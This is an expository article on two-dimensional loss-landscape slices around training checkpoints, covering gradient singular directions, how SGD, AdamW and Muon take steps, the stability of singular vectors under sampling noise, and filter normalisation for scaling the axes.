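# Two-dimensional loss-landscape slices around training checkpoints: construction, limits and what they show about optimizers

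## The loss surface, a checkpoint and a slice

A loss-landscape slice is a plot of how a neural network's error changes as its weights move away from one fixed setting along two chosen directions. Researchers draw these plots to see how the error behaves around the weights that an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts them during training, has reached. A slice covers only two dimensions out of millions, and whoever draws it picks which two. It therefore leaves out most of the surface, even though it looks like a map of hills and valleys and people tend to read it as one.

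### Weights, loss and curvature

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Listed in a fixed order, the weights are the coordinates of a single point, θ, in a space with one dimension per weight. Even for a small language model, this space has more than a hundred million dimensions. The loss, L(θ), is a number that measures how badly the network does with those weights. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) writes it as the average of a penalty for each training example. In a language model, the penalty is large when the network gave a low probability to the actual next word. The loss values at all possible θ make up the loss surface.

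Going through the whole training set at every step would take far too much computation, so an optimizer estimates L from the average penalty on a batch, a small random sample of the data. From the batch it also computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the optimizer moves in roughly the opposite direction. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one step of this process, and it is the centre of a slice.

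The gradient gives the slope at a point but not how the slope changes nearby. That takes second derivatives, one for every pair of weights, and the table that holds them all is the Hessian. For any one direction of unit length the Hessian gives a single number, the directional curvature, which is positive where the surface bends upward like a bowl and negative where it bends downward like a dome. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, combine slope and curvature in the usual approximation for one training step. If W is a matrix of weights, G its gradient, and the optimizer subtracts Z from W, the loss falls by

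L(W) − L(W − Z) ≈ ⟨G, Z⟩ − ½⟨Z, H[Z]⟩.

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add the products", and H[Z] is the rate at which the gradient changes as W moves along Z. The first term is how much the step would reduce the loss if the surface were linear. The second is how much positive curvature shrinks that reduction. A model with 124 million weights, the size that Wang and colleagues trained, has a Hessian with about 15 million billion entries, so nobody writes it out in full. Measuring the loss along one or two directions takes much less computation.

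### A slice worked by hand

The formula for a slice is

f(α, β) = L(θ + α d₁ + β d₂).

Here θ is the checkpoint, d₁ and d₂ are two fixed directions (each a list of numbers as long as θ), and the coordinates α and β set how far to move along each. At α = β = 0 the network is the checkpoint. To draw the slice, one chooses a window, say −1 to 1 for both coordinates, lays a grid over it, sets the weights to each grid point in turn and records the loss. No training happens during this process, and nearly every point on the plot is a temporary network used only to measure the loss there.

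A "network" with three weights is enough to show how much depends on the directions. Let the loss be

L(x, y, z) = 5 + 10x² + y² − z²

and let the checkpoint be θ = (0, 0, 1), where the loss is 4. The gradient there is (0, 0, −2). The Hessian has 20, 2 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The first slice lies in the plane where x and y vary, with d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1, 0), and is given by f(α, β) = 4 + 10α² + β². Its contours are ellipses around the centre, a little over three times as long as they are wide. The loss rises from 4 at the centre to 15 at the corners of the window, so the checkpoint looks like the bottom of a bowl.

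If y and z vary instead, with d₁ = (0, 1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0, 1), the slice becomes f(α, β) = 5 + α² − (1 + β)². The loss at the centre is still 4, but it drops to 1 at the top edge of the window and rises to 5 at the bottom edge, so the checkpoint sits partway down a slope. Both plots are correct. The gradient at this point lies entirely along z, which the first plane holds fixed, so the first plot can't show the slope. The second plane leaves out x, the direction with by far the strongest curvature.

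### Singular values of a gradient matrix

With three weights it is easy to list the candidate directions. With a hundred million, something has to single a few of them out, and one candidate is the gradient itself. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, and the gradient for a weight matrix is a matrix G of the same shape. The singular value decomposition writes any such matrix as a sum,

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

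The vectors u₁, u₂, … have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the v's. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are never negative. Each product uᵢvᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. It is also a direction in which one can move the weights, called a singular direction.

For example, the gradient G with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has singular values 9 and 1. The first singular direction has ½ in every entry, and the second has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Adding 9 times the first to the second recovers G, with 4½ + ½ = 5 on the diagonal and 4½ − ½ = 4 off it. Each singular value is also the slope of the loss along its direction, so a short move of length t raises the loss by about 9t along the first direction and by about t along the second. No rank-one direction of unit length is steeper than the first.

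In real language models the imbalance is much greater than nine to one. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, trained a 12-layer model and found gradient singular values spread over many orders of magnitude. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, examined running sums of gradients in a model with 2.8 billion weights. In each matrix that they plotted, one singular value was far larger than the rest, often by a factor of ten or more, while the others clustered near zero. The leading direction is the one that belongs to the largest singular value, and a bulk direction is one that belongs to a value in the middle of the cluster.

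### How SGD, AdamW and Muon take a step

Optimizers handle this imbalance differently. All three considered here smooth the gradient over time, because the gradient from a single batch is noisy. The simplest method keeps a momentum matrix M and replaces it at each step with μM + G, where G is the current gradient and μ is below one. At μ = 0.95, a common value, a gradient from 14 steps back still has about half the weight of the current one.

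Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then subtracts ηM from the weights, where the learning rate η sets the step size. It multiplies all of M's singular values by η, so their ratios stay the same. If M is the example matrix, the step along the leading direction is nine times as long as the step along the other.

AdamW computes the step for each weight separately. Its core comes from *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014). The optimizer keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. A weight with small but steady gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients. The W stands for weight decay, a slight shrinking of all weights towards zero, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) separated from the gradient step in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*.

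AdamW updates each weight separately, so its effect on singular values depends on how the matrix's entries are arranged. In the simplest case, the first step of training, both averages contain only one gradient, and the ratio is plus or minus one for every weight. *Phases of Muon* (2026) uses the same sign rule throughout as a simple stand-in for Adam. Applied to the example matrix, the rule gives a matrix of ones, whose singular values are 2 and 0, so the smaller direction is lost. Applied to the matrix with rows (9, 1) and (1, −1), it makes the singular values equal, changing them from about 9.1 and 1.1 to 1.41 each.

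Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced, keeps the singular vectors of the momentum matrix and sets every singular value to one. The step is therefore η times u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, which has the same length along each singular direction. For the example matrix, that sum is the identity matrix. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) attributes the difference between Adam and Muon to how the size of a step is measured. Steepest descent gives the sign rule if a step is measured by its largest entry, and Muon's rule if it is measured by its largest singular value.

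Computing singular vectors exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation called Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides the momentum matrix by its overall size and then applies a polynomial several times, which changes the singular values but not the singular vectors. PyTorch's *Muon* defaults to five rounds of 3.4445x − 4.775x³ + 2.0315x⁵. On the example matrix, this turns 9 and 1 into roughly 0.70 and 0.75. These values are nearly equal but not equal to one, and the weaker direction gets a slightly longer step. Goyal and Ramkumar give the usual range as 0.5 to 1.5. Very small singular values can stay well below that range, because five rounds multiply them by at most about 480. A direction that starts at a hundred-thousandth of the matrix's size still gets almost no step.

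Muon is also meant for only part of a network. According to PyTorch's documentation, it should optimize the two-dimensional weight matrices of hidden layers, while a standard optimizer such as AdamW handles biases and embeddings (the table that turns words into vectors). This combination has spread quickly. Magakyan and colleagues list Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon.

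Researchers disagree about whether the small singular directions should get a full-length step. In *HTMuon*, Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that noise dominates these directions. Their optimizer raises each singular value to a power p, where p = 1 is SGD with momentum and p = 0 is Muon, and they use p = 0.125. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.80 to 27.88 in a model with 60 million weights, but only from 16.81 to 16.79 in one with 350 million. Goyal and Ramkumar tested the question by equalising only part of the spectrum. Setting all but the few largest singular values to one gave a final loss of 3.309, against 3.280 for full Muon. Setting only the largest ones to one gave 3.425 at best, worse than the 3.396 from AdamW with a gradual learning-rate warm-up. So the small directions contain useful information. The two results conflict less than they seem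 to, because p = 0.125 shrinks a ratio of a thousand to one between singular values to about 2.4 to one, much closer to Muon than to SGD.

### From line plots to singular directions

Researchers first plotted the loss along straight lines through weight space. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, took two settings of the weights, θ₀ and θ₁, and measured the loss at (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ for a series of values of α. When θ₀ was the random starting weights and θ₁ the trained weights, the loss fell along a smooth, "approximately convex" curve in most of the networks they tried. They concluded that such tasks are relatively easy to optimize.

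The conclusion did not carry over to larger networks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, found the same smooth curve on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For ResNet-50, a much bigger image classifier, the loss stayed near its starting value along the whole line and fell only at the trained weights. When the line instead started a little way into training, from about iteration 16 of 62,560, it crossed a hump of higher loss in two mid-sized networks.

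Goodfellow and colleagues also drew surfaces, but their second axis was the distance between the line and the path of training. The direction of that axis changed from one training step to the next, so those plots are not slices through a single plane. As a check, they plotted the loss on a true plane through the trained weights, in random directions, and saw almost no variation.

Li and colleagues got informative plots from random planes by using the two-direction formula at high resolution with filter normalisation, which scales each part of a random direction to the size of the matching weights. Their contour plots showed smooth basins for deep image classifiers with skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) and jagged terrain for the same networks without them. *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon* (Long, Gu and Xie, 2026) instead uses the gradient to choose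 the plane, and plots slices of a 160-million-weight language model along a leading and a bulk singular direction.

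## Building a slice from gradient singular vectors

### The protocol step by step

Long and colleagues drew their slices during two training runs of LLaMA-160M, a small version of Meta's LLaMA language model. One run used AdamW throughout, and the other used Muon in its usual combination with AdamW. Both ran for 10,000 steps, and each step used 512 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. At steps 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000, they froze the training state, drew a slice and resumed the run.

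The slice moves a single matrix, the down_proj matrix of the tenth layer. Every layer of a LLaMA model contains a block that widens each token's vector, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the vector again, and down_proj does the narrowing. All other weights keep their checkpoint values. With W for this matrix, the procedure is:

```
W0 = copy of W
G  = average over 50 batches of the gradient with respect to W
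U, sigma, V = svd(G)
D1 = U[:,1]   V[:,1]^T          # leading direction
D2 = U[:,500] V[:,500]^T        # bulk direction
for alpha in 41 evenly spaced values from -1 to 1:
    for beta in 41 evenly spaced values from -1 to 1:
        W = W0 + alpha*D1 + beta*D2
        F[alpha, beta] = average loss over 10 batches
W = W0
resume training
```

The averaged gradient is an estimate from a sample of the data, although Long and colleagues call it "exact", and this matters for the second axis. They chose pair 500 to represent the bulk because it lies well inside the crowded part of the spectrum.

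The grid has 41 × 41 = 1,681 points. Each point takes ten forward passes (runs of the network that compute the loss but no gradient), so one slice needs 16,810 forward passes. Computing the directions takes only 50 gradients and one decomposition. The paper gives the amount of data as 50 times the batch size for the gradients and 10 times for the loss at each point, but doesn't specify which batch size. With the full training batch of 512 sequences, a single slice would process about 8.8 billion tokens, more than the 5.2 billion in the whole training run. A smaller batch that fits on one GPU is more likely, in which case the 50 gradient batches hold much less data than 50 training steps.

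Most of this computation comes from the second dimension. Long and colleagues measure the spike range along the line β = 0, which has 41 grid points and needs 410 evaluations. Measuring that range alone avoids 98% of the computation for the full slice.

The perturbed matrix needs a more precise number format than bfloat16, which Long and colleagues used for training and which keeps between two and three significant digits. In a matrix with a million entries, a direction of length one has typical entries of about 0.001, so one grid step of 0.05 changes a typical weight by 0.00005. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change that small rounds back to the original weight. In bfloat16, some weights would therefore keep their checkpoint values at the grid points closest to the centre. Rounding also makes it better to restore W from a stored copy than to subtract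 the last displacement.

### What the construction guarantees

Two properties follow from the algebra alone. For any two singular directions of the same matrix,

⟨uᵢvᵢᵀ, uⱼvⱼᵀ⟩ = (uᵢ · uⱼ)(vᵢ · vⱼ).

When i and j differ, both factors on the right are zero, so the two axes are perpendicular. When i = j, both factors are one, so each direction has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of one. Long and colleagues also divide each direction by its norm, which changes nothing beyond rounding. Distances on the plot therefore equal distances in weight space. The point (α, β) is √(α² + β²) from the checkpoint, and the corners of the window are 1.41 from it.

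At the centre, the slope along uᵢvᵢᵀ is ⟨G, uᵢvᵢᵀ⟩ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ = σᵢ, because the other terms of the decomposition contribute zero, as in the earlier two-by-two example. When the slice is computed on the batches that produced the gradient, its slope there is therefore σ₁ along α and σ₅₀₀ along β.

Singular values are never negative, so on those batches the loss at the centre always rises towards positive α and β and falls towards negative α and β. This tilt comes from the construction and would appear even at a checkpoint where the gradient over all the training data was exactly zero, because the G from 50 batches would then consist of sampling noise and still have positive singular values.

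On another batch, with gradient G′, the slope along the same direction is uᵢᵀG′vᵢ, which may differ from σᵢ and can be negative. For the leading direction, the slope on fresh data is lower than σ₁ on average, because u₁ and v₁ are the unit vectors that maximize uᵀGv and so fit the noise in G along with the signal.

The α-axis, u₁v₁ᵀ, is the steepest rank-one direction, but G contains only first derivatives, so the construction does not determine whether the surface bends up or down along it. That can be determined only from the measured losses. Long and colleagues describe the axis as "the dominant negative curvature or primary deterministic drift", and the construction supports "drift" but not "negative curvature".

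A program may return −u₁ and −v₁ in place of u₁ and v₁, because a singular vector is determined only up to sign (O'Rourke, Vu and Wang, 2013, *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*). Their product is the same either way, so the slice does not change.

Calculating the u's and v's separately can flip the sign of a direction. The u's are the eigenvectors of GGᵀ (the vectors that this matrix stretches without turning), and the v's are the eigenvectors of GᵀG, but the signs from two separate decompositions may not match. For the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the leading direction could have −½ in every entry instead of ½. The slope would then be −9 instead of 9, and the slice would be a mirror image of the correct one.

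If two singular values are nearly equal, the separate decompositions may also list them in different orders. The second axis might then be u₅₀₀v₅₀₁ᵀ, whose slope on the gradient batches is exactly zero, so it would look flat at the centre no matter how steep the surface was along the correctly paired directions.

Long and colleagues also collect covariance matrices of the gradient's rows and columns, but they avoid the problem by taking both vectors of each pair from one decomposition of the averaged gradient. If only u is available, its matching partner is v = Gᵀu/σ.

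### Why pair 1 can be stable and pair 500 is poorly determined

The formulas above hold for whatever G the 50 batches give, but they don't show whether a different 50 batches would give a G with similar singular directions.

Write G = S + E, where S is the gradient over all the training data and E is the sampling error, and let ‖E‖ be the largest singular value of E. From a theorem that Wedin proved in 1972, O'Rourke and colleagues derive a simple bound for the first singular vector:

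sin(angle between true and estimated vector) ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σ₁ − σ₂),

where the σ's belong to S. What matters is the size of the error relative to the gap between neighbouring singular values. A vector in the middle of the spectrum has neighbours on both sides, so the smaller of the two gaps counts:

gₖ = min(σₖ₋₁ − σₖ, σₖ − σₖ₊₁).

*Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) uses this two-sided gap for singular vectors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove the matching bound, 2‖E‖/gₖ, for the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices. We can apply it to the singular vectors of a gradient G by placing G and Gᵀ in the off-diagonal blocks of a larger symmetric matrix, whose nonzero eigenvalues are the singular values of G and their negatives.

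An example from O'Rourke and colleagues shows how sensitive singular vectors are to small errors when their singular values are nearly equal. A matrix with 1.001 and 0.999 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular vectors along the coordinate axes. Adding an error with rows (−0.001, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.001) gives a matrix with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1), and turns the singular vectors by 45 degrees. The singular values are still 1.001 and 0.999, so the rotation can't be detected from them. Adding the same error to a matrix with 9 and 1 on its diagonal turns the vectors by less than a hundredth of a degree.

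Pair 500 is in the same situation as the first matrix. The 498 gaps between σ₂ and σ₅₀₀ add up to less than σ₂, so the average gap is at most about 0.2% of σ₂. For a gap of that size, the bound is informative only if ‖E‖ is below 0.1% of σ₂. Averaging over batches reduces independent errors in proportion to the square root of the number of batches. If the error from a single batch is about as large as σ₂, averaging 50 batches reduces it to 14% of σ₂, and reducing it to 0.1% would take a million batches.

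A failed bound does not prove that the vectors move, but there is also theory for the typical case. *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* (Bun, Bouchaud and Potters, 2016) calculates how closely the eigenvectors of two independent noisy copies of the same symmetric matrix agree. For an N × N matrix, the squared overlap between bulk eigenvectors is on the order of 1/N, or about 0.001 for a thousand rows, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. According to *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016), bulk eigenvectors estimated from a sample seem to contain very little information about the true ones. An eigenvector whose eigenvalue is well separated from the bulk keeps a substantial overlap with its true counterpart. Both papers assume simpler noise than a language model's gradients have, but there is little reason to expect closer agreement for pair 500 of those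 gradients.

The second axis, u₅₀₀v₅₀₀ᵀ, is therefore close to a random draw from a large family of directions with similar slopes. A plot along it can still illustrate how the loss behaves along a typical bulk direction, provided that other directions in the family give similar plots. However, it is not a particular feature of the surface that one could follow from checkpoint to checkpoint.

The case for pair 1 is better, but it depends on assumptions. Long and colleagues write that the error in a gradient is often much larger than σ₁ − σ₂, so the classical bound gives no information. Their theory avoids this problem by assuming that the true signal is spread over many rows and columns and that the errors in the matrix entries are independent. They did not derive either assumption from the down_proj matrix they plotted.

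The classical bound is pessimistic, however, because it allows for the worst possible error. In the version of Wedin's theorem in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), the numerator contains only the part of E that acts on the relevant singular vectors, which can be small for random errors. O'Rourke and colleagues added random errors of plus or minus one to every entry of a 400 × 400 matrix of rank two, with a leading singular value of 200 and a gap of 8. This makes ‖E‖ about 40 and the bound about 10, which is uninformative because a sine can never exceed 1. In their simulations the sine was nearly always below 0.2.

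Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also provide direct evidence from a language model in *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later*. They froze the weights of a small GPT-style network at step 3,000 of 5,100 and collected gradients from many batches. As they averaged over more of these gradients, the small singular values fell much further than the leading ones. This opened a gap between the two groups, and a larger gap makes the leading directions more stable.

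The main worry about pair 1 is that gradient noise can also have large singular values. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (Jiang, Semenov and Stich, 2026) splits single-batch gradients into a signal, estimated from very large batches, and a remainder. The remainder often contained spikes, a few singular values far larger than the signal's, in directions almost perpendicular to the signal's main ones. The leading direction of a single batch can therefore be noise. Averaging helps, since a spike that occurs in only one of 50 batches shrinks by a factor of 50. But the paper describes spikes orders of magnitude larger than the signal, and one that was a hundred times larger would still be twice as large as the signal after averaging.

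### Comparing directions from two halves of the batches

The protocol has no step that checks whether the directions are reproducible, but adding one would be cheap. Instead of keeping one running average of 50 gradients, keep two averages of 25. Decompose each, and for any pair k compute

overlap = (uₖ · uₖ′)(vₖ · vₖ′),

where the primes mark the second half. This is the inner product of the two rank-one directions, so flipping the signs of uₖ and vₖ together does not affect it. A value near 1 means that both halves found the same direction. Two unrelated directions in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would typically have an overlap of about 0.001 in size. The check needs no extra gradients, only two more decompositions of one matrix.

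Each half is about 1.4 times as noisy as the full average, so the test is slightly too strict. The overlap between the halves also understates how close each is to the true direction, because both contain errors. If those errors are unrelated, the square root of the overlap estimates how well each half matches the true direction, so an overlap of 0.81 between the halves suggests an overlap of about 0.9 with the true direction. The test is meant to catch noise spikes from a single batch, which would appear in only one half and give an overlap near zero.

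Statisticians already use similar procedures. *Determining number of factors under stability considerations* (2024) splits a dataset into random halves, compares the spaces spanned by the k leading eigenvectors of each half, and repeats this over many splits. Once k exceeds the number of real factors, each space contains at least one noise direction, and the measured instability is close to its maximum of 1. Applied to gradients, the same procedure would show how many leading directions are reproducible.

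For the bulk, an overlap near zero at k = 500 may mean that the same direction sits at another position in the other half, such as 503, or that it has no counterpart there. Computing the overlaps of pair 500 with every pair in the other half distinguishes these cases. One nearby overlap will be large if the direction has only changed places, whereas many pairs will have small overlaps if it is mostly noise.

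Even then, the most important question is whether the loss curve depends on which pair is used. This can be checked by plotting the loss along pair 500 from each half, or along pairs 480, 500 and 520 from the full average, and comparing the curves. Similar curves would justify using any one of these pairs to represent the bulk. For the spike range, where Long and colleagues report a large difference between Muon and AdamW, only pair 1 needs to pass the test, because β stays at about zero in that measurement.

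### Momentum, weights and probes that move every matrix

Other studies plot or measure the loss along "singular directions" that come from matrices other than the gradient. *Spectral Allocation* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the optimizer's momentum matrix M, also called the momentum buffer. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the weights. Both studies also move many weight matrices at once.

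| Study | Matrix decomposed | Weights moved | Length of a step of 1 | Slope at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | averaged gradient at the checkpoint | one matrix | 1 | σᵢ on the gradient batches |
| Wu and colleagues | momentum buffer | 72 matrices | depends on the matrices' shapes | not fixed by the construction |
| Shivagunde and colleagues | weights | every two-dimensional matrix | depends on the weights' singular values | not fixed by the construction |

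The momentum buffer M can have about as little sampling noise as Long and colleagues' average of 50 batches. At a momentum coefficient of 0.95, its weighted average reduces independent noise as much as a plain average of 39 batches would. However, M also contains gradients computed at earlier weights, so part of it is out of date.

If u and v are a singular pair of M, the slope of the loss at the checkpoint is uᵀGv, not the singular value of M. This slope can be close to zero if the surface has changed since the older gradients entered the buffer. However, Muon moves the weights along these directions. The gradient's singular directions are therefore suited to studying the surface at a checkpoint, and the buffer's to studying the optimizer's next step. Wu and colleagues study the next step, asking how large a step along each direction would reduce the loss most on held-out data.

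Their probe for rank d takes the d-th singular direction from each of 72 matrices, scales it by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape, and moves all 72 together. An optimizer also changes all the matrices at once, so this comes closer to real training than moving down_proj alone. It also measures a different quantity. If Dⱼ is the direction for matrix j, the second derivative along the joint move is

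Σⱼ ⟨Dⱼ, H[Dⱼ]⟩ + Σⱼ≠ₗ ⟨Dⱼ, H[Dₗ]⟩.

The first sum adds up the curvatures that 72 separate one-matrix probes would measure. The second contains the interactions within the 2,556 pairs of matrices, which no one-matrix slice includes.

These interactions can dominate the joint curvature. Suppose that every Dⱼ has length one and curvature c. If the interactions are all zero, the curvature along the joint direction, rescaled to length one, is also c. If every interaction equals c, that curvature is 72c. The down_proj slice can therefore show a wide, gentle bowl even when the loss rises steeply as the whole network moves. The reverse can also happen, because negative interactions lower the joint curvature.

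Shivagunde and colleagues had another purpose. They wanted to know whether methods that save memory by training with low-rank matrices, which have few nonzero singular values, reach the same kind of solution as ordinary training. They compared ordinary training with five such methods in models of 60, 130 and 350 million weights. For each two-dimensional weight matrix W = UΣVᵀ, they formed the direction

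δ⁽ᵏ⁾ = σₖuₖvₖᵀ

and measured the validation loss at θ + αδ⁽ᵏ⁾, with δ⁽ᵏ⁾ covering all the matrices together. They call these "PCA directions", after principal component analysis. Here σₖ is a singular value of the weights, and the formula has a simple meaning. Adding αδ⁽ᵏ⁾ multiplies the k-th singular value of every matrix by 1 + α, so α = −1 deletes that component and α = 1 doubles it. The probe therefore tests how much the trained network depends on the exact strength of one of its own components. The gradient plays no part in choosing the direction, and the slope at the centre can have either sign.

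Sharpness here is the average rise in loss over equal moves forward and backward along a line. Averaging over both cancels the slope and leaves mostly the curvature. Along the leading weight direction, ordinary training had a smaller rise than most of the low-rank methods. GaLore, which compresses the gradients before the optimizer uses them, had a moderate-to-large rise there but was fairly flat along random directions. Ordinary training showed the opposite pattern, so whether it or GaLore appeared to sit in the flatter region depended on the direction chosen.

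Because the step length grows with σₖ, the same α moves different models by different distances. The leading singular value was about 3 for GaLore and reached about 40 for Fira, a related method that adds back part of what the compression removes, so at equal α Fira's weights moved about 13 times as far. If the loss is roughly quadratic, an equal rise in loss would mean that Fira's curvature per unit length was nearly 180 times lower than GaLore's. Fira's loss rose the least of all, so comparing the models at equal distances would make it look even flatter. GaLore would still look sharper than ordinary training, because its loss rose more even though its leading singular value was smaller than ordinary training's, which was between 4 and 7.

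Other comparisons in the study could change with the units, and Shivagunde and colleagues consider it an open question how to normalise them. They also had only one training run per method and model size, so they could not tell how much of a difference was due to chance. When they looked for measurements that would help predict performance on other tasks, the eight they selected did not include sharpness along a line, in either random or singular directions.

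## Setting the scale of the axes: filter normalisation and its alternatives

A coordinate of 1 on a slice corresponds to moving the weights by the length of the direction vector, so the choice of that length sets the scale of the axis. This choice matters most when comparing two slices. Moving a matrix by a fixed distance is a larger relative change when its weights are smaller, and two networks can behave identically even though their weights differ greatly in size.

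### Equivalent networks with different slopes and curvatures

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, based their argument on the ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. So if a network has weight matrices θ₁ and θ₂ with a ReLU between them, multiplying θ₁ by c and dividing θ₂ by c leaves the output unchanged for every input.

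The derivatives of the loss do change. The gradient with respect to θ₁ shrinks by a factor of c, and the gradient with respect to θ₂ grows by the same factor. The Hessian block for θ₁ shrinks by a factor of c², and the block for θ₂ grows by c².

The effect is already visible with two weights, a and b, and the loss

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Only the product ab matters, so the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are the same network, with zero loss. At (1, 1), increasing either weight by 1 raises the loss to 0.5. At (10, 0.1), increasing a by 1 raises the loss to only 0.005, while increasing b by 1 raises it to 50. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second.

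Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer where the Hessian is not zero, there are equivalent networks with arbitrarily high sharpness. If flatness is instead defined as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant, it is infinite for every minimum with nonzero weight matrices, so it can't rank them. They were challenging the popular idea that flat minima explain why networks do well on new data, but their argument applies equally to slices. It proves that misleading pairs of networks exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

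### Filter normalisation and the VGG-9 experiment

Li and colleagues found such a pair in ordinary training. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192. They plotted the loss along the straight line through the two solutions. The small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one, as the flat-minimum idea predicted. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, the large-batch solution looked flat and the small-batch one looked sharp. The small-batch network had the lower test error both times.

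The size of the weights explains the reversal. In one pass through the 50,000 training images, the optimizer makes about 390 updates with the small batches and about 6 with the large ones. Without weight decay, the weights kept growing during training, so the small-batch run ended with larger weights because it made more updates. With weight decay, each update also shrank the weights, and the same run ended with smaller ones. VGG-9 contains batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer to a standard variance, so the size of the weights made no difference to the predictions. But a fixed displacement is a larger fraction of a small weight, so in both experiments the network with the smaller weights looked sharper in the plots.

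To remove this effect, Li and colleagues introduced filter normalisation. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of an ordinary layer. They draw a random direction d and rescale the part that belongs to each filter:

dᵢⱼ ← ‖θᵢⱼ‖ · dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖,

where θᵢⱼ is filter j of layer i and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. At α = 1, every filter has moved by a distance equal to its own norm. If someone multiplies one layer by c and divides the next by c, the direction scales in the same way. Each point on the new slice is then a rescaled copy of the network at the same point on the old slice, and the two slices are identical.

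With filter-normalised directions, the large differences in the VGG-9 plots disappeared. The large-batch solutions still looked slightly sharper, and they had higher test error. Li and colleagues concluded that sharpness in filter-normalised plots correlates well with test error. They judged this by eye from a modest number of image classifiers, so the correlation is less well supported than the finding that unnormalised plots can mislead, which the reversal shows directly.

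"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" also compares filter normalisation with two simpler options. With no normalisation, the apparent sharpness did not match the test error, and the shape of the minima was visible only after the window was narrowed from ±1 to ±0.2. Layer normalisation here means scaling each layer's part of the direction to the same norm as that layer's weights. Like filter normalisation, it cancels the effect of multiplying all of a layer's weights by a constant, but in one case the flatter plot belonged to the network with the worse test error.

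A likely reason is that batch normalisation makes the network's output independent of each filter's scale. Suppose a layer has two filters with the same number of weights, one with norm 10 and the other with norm 0.1. The layer's norm is about 10, and a random direction with that norm moves each filter by about 7, which is 70% of the large filter's norm and 70 times the small one's. Filter normalisation moves each filter by 100% of its own norm.

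### A factor of ten in a LLaMA feed-forward block

LLaMA uses a smooth activation function called SiLU instead of the ReLU, and multiplying the input of SiLU by 10 does not multiply its output by 10. The rescaling problem remains, however, because part of each feed-forward block has no activation function. The block computes

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Two matrices, gate_proj and up_proj, widen the token's vector x. Since W_up x enters the product directly, dividing up_proj by 10 divides the whole product by 10. Multiplying down_proj by 10 restores the output exactly.

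Now consider a slice like that of Long and colleagues, which moves only down_proj along singular directions of length one. Let L(W) be the original loss as a function of down_proj, and W₀ its value at the checkpoint. In the rescaled network, down_proj starts at 10W₀, and the slice along a direction D shows

L((10W₀ + αD) / 10) = L(W₀ + (α/10)D).

The slope with respect to α is a tenth of the original and the curvature a hundredth. D is the same in both networks, because dividing the gradient by 10 changes its singular values but not its singular vectors. Rescaling has only stretched the axis, so the window from −1 to 1 now shows what the window from −0.1 to 0.1 showed before.

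Suppose the original loss along the leading direction is 3 + 2α + 5α². Within the window it varies between 2.8 and 10, a spike range of 7.2. After rescaling, the loss is 3 + 0.2α + 0.05α², which varies between 2.85 and 3.25, a spike range of 0.4. The new slice looks 18 times flatter, although the two networks give the same output for every input. A slice of up_proj would instead have ten times the slope and a hundred times the curvature.

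### Row-by-row scaling changes a singular direction

Filter normalisation was designed for random directions, which have no structure that rescaling their rows could damage. In a singular direction uvᵀ, the relative sizes of the rows are part of the direction, so rescaling each row separately can distort it.

In down_proj, a filter is a row, because each row produces one entry of the output vector. Row i of uvᵀ is uᵢvᵀ, and since v has length one, the norm of that row is |uᵢ|. If wᵢ is row i of the weights, filter normalisation replaces the row with

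‖wᵢ‖ · uᵢvᵀ / |uᵢ| = sign(uᵢ) ‖wᵢ‖ vᵀ.

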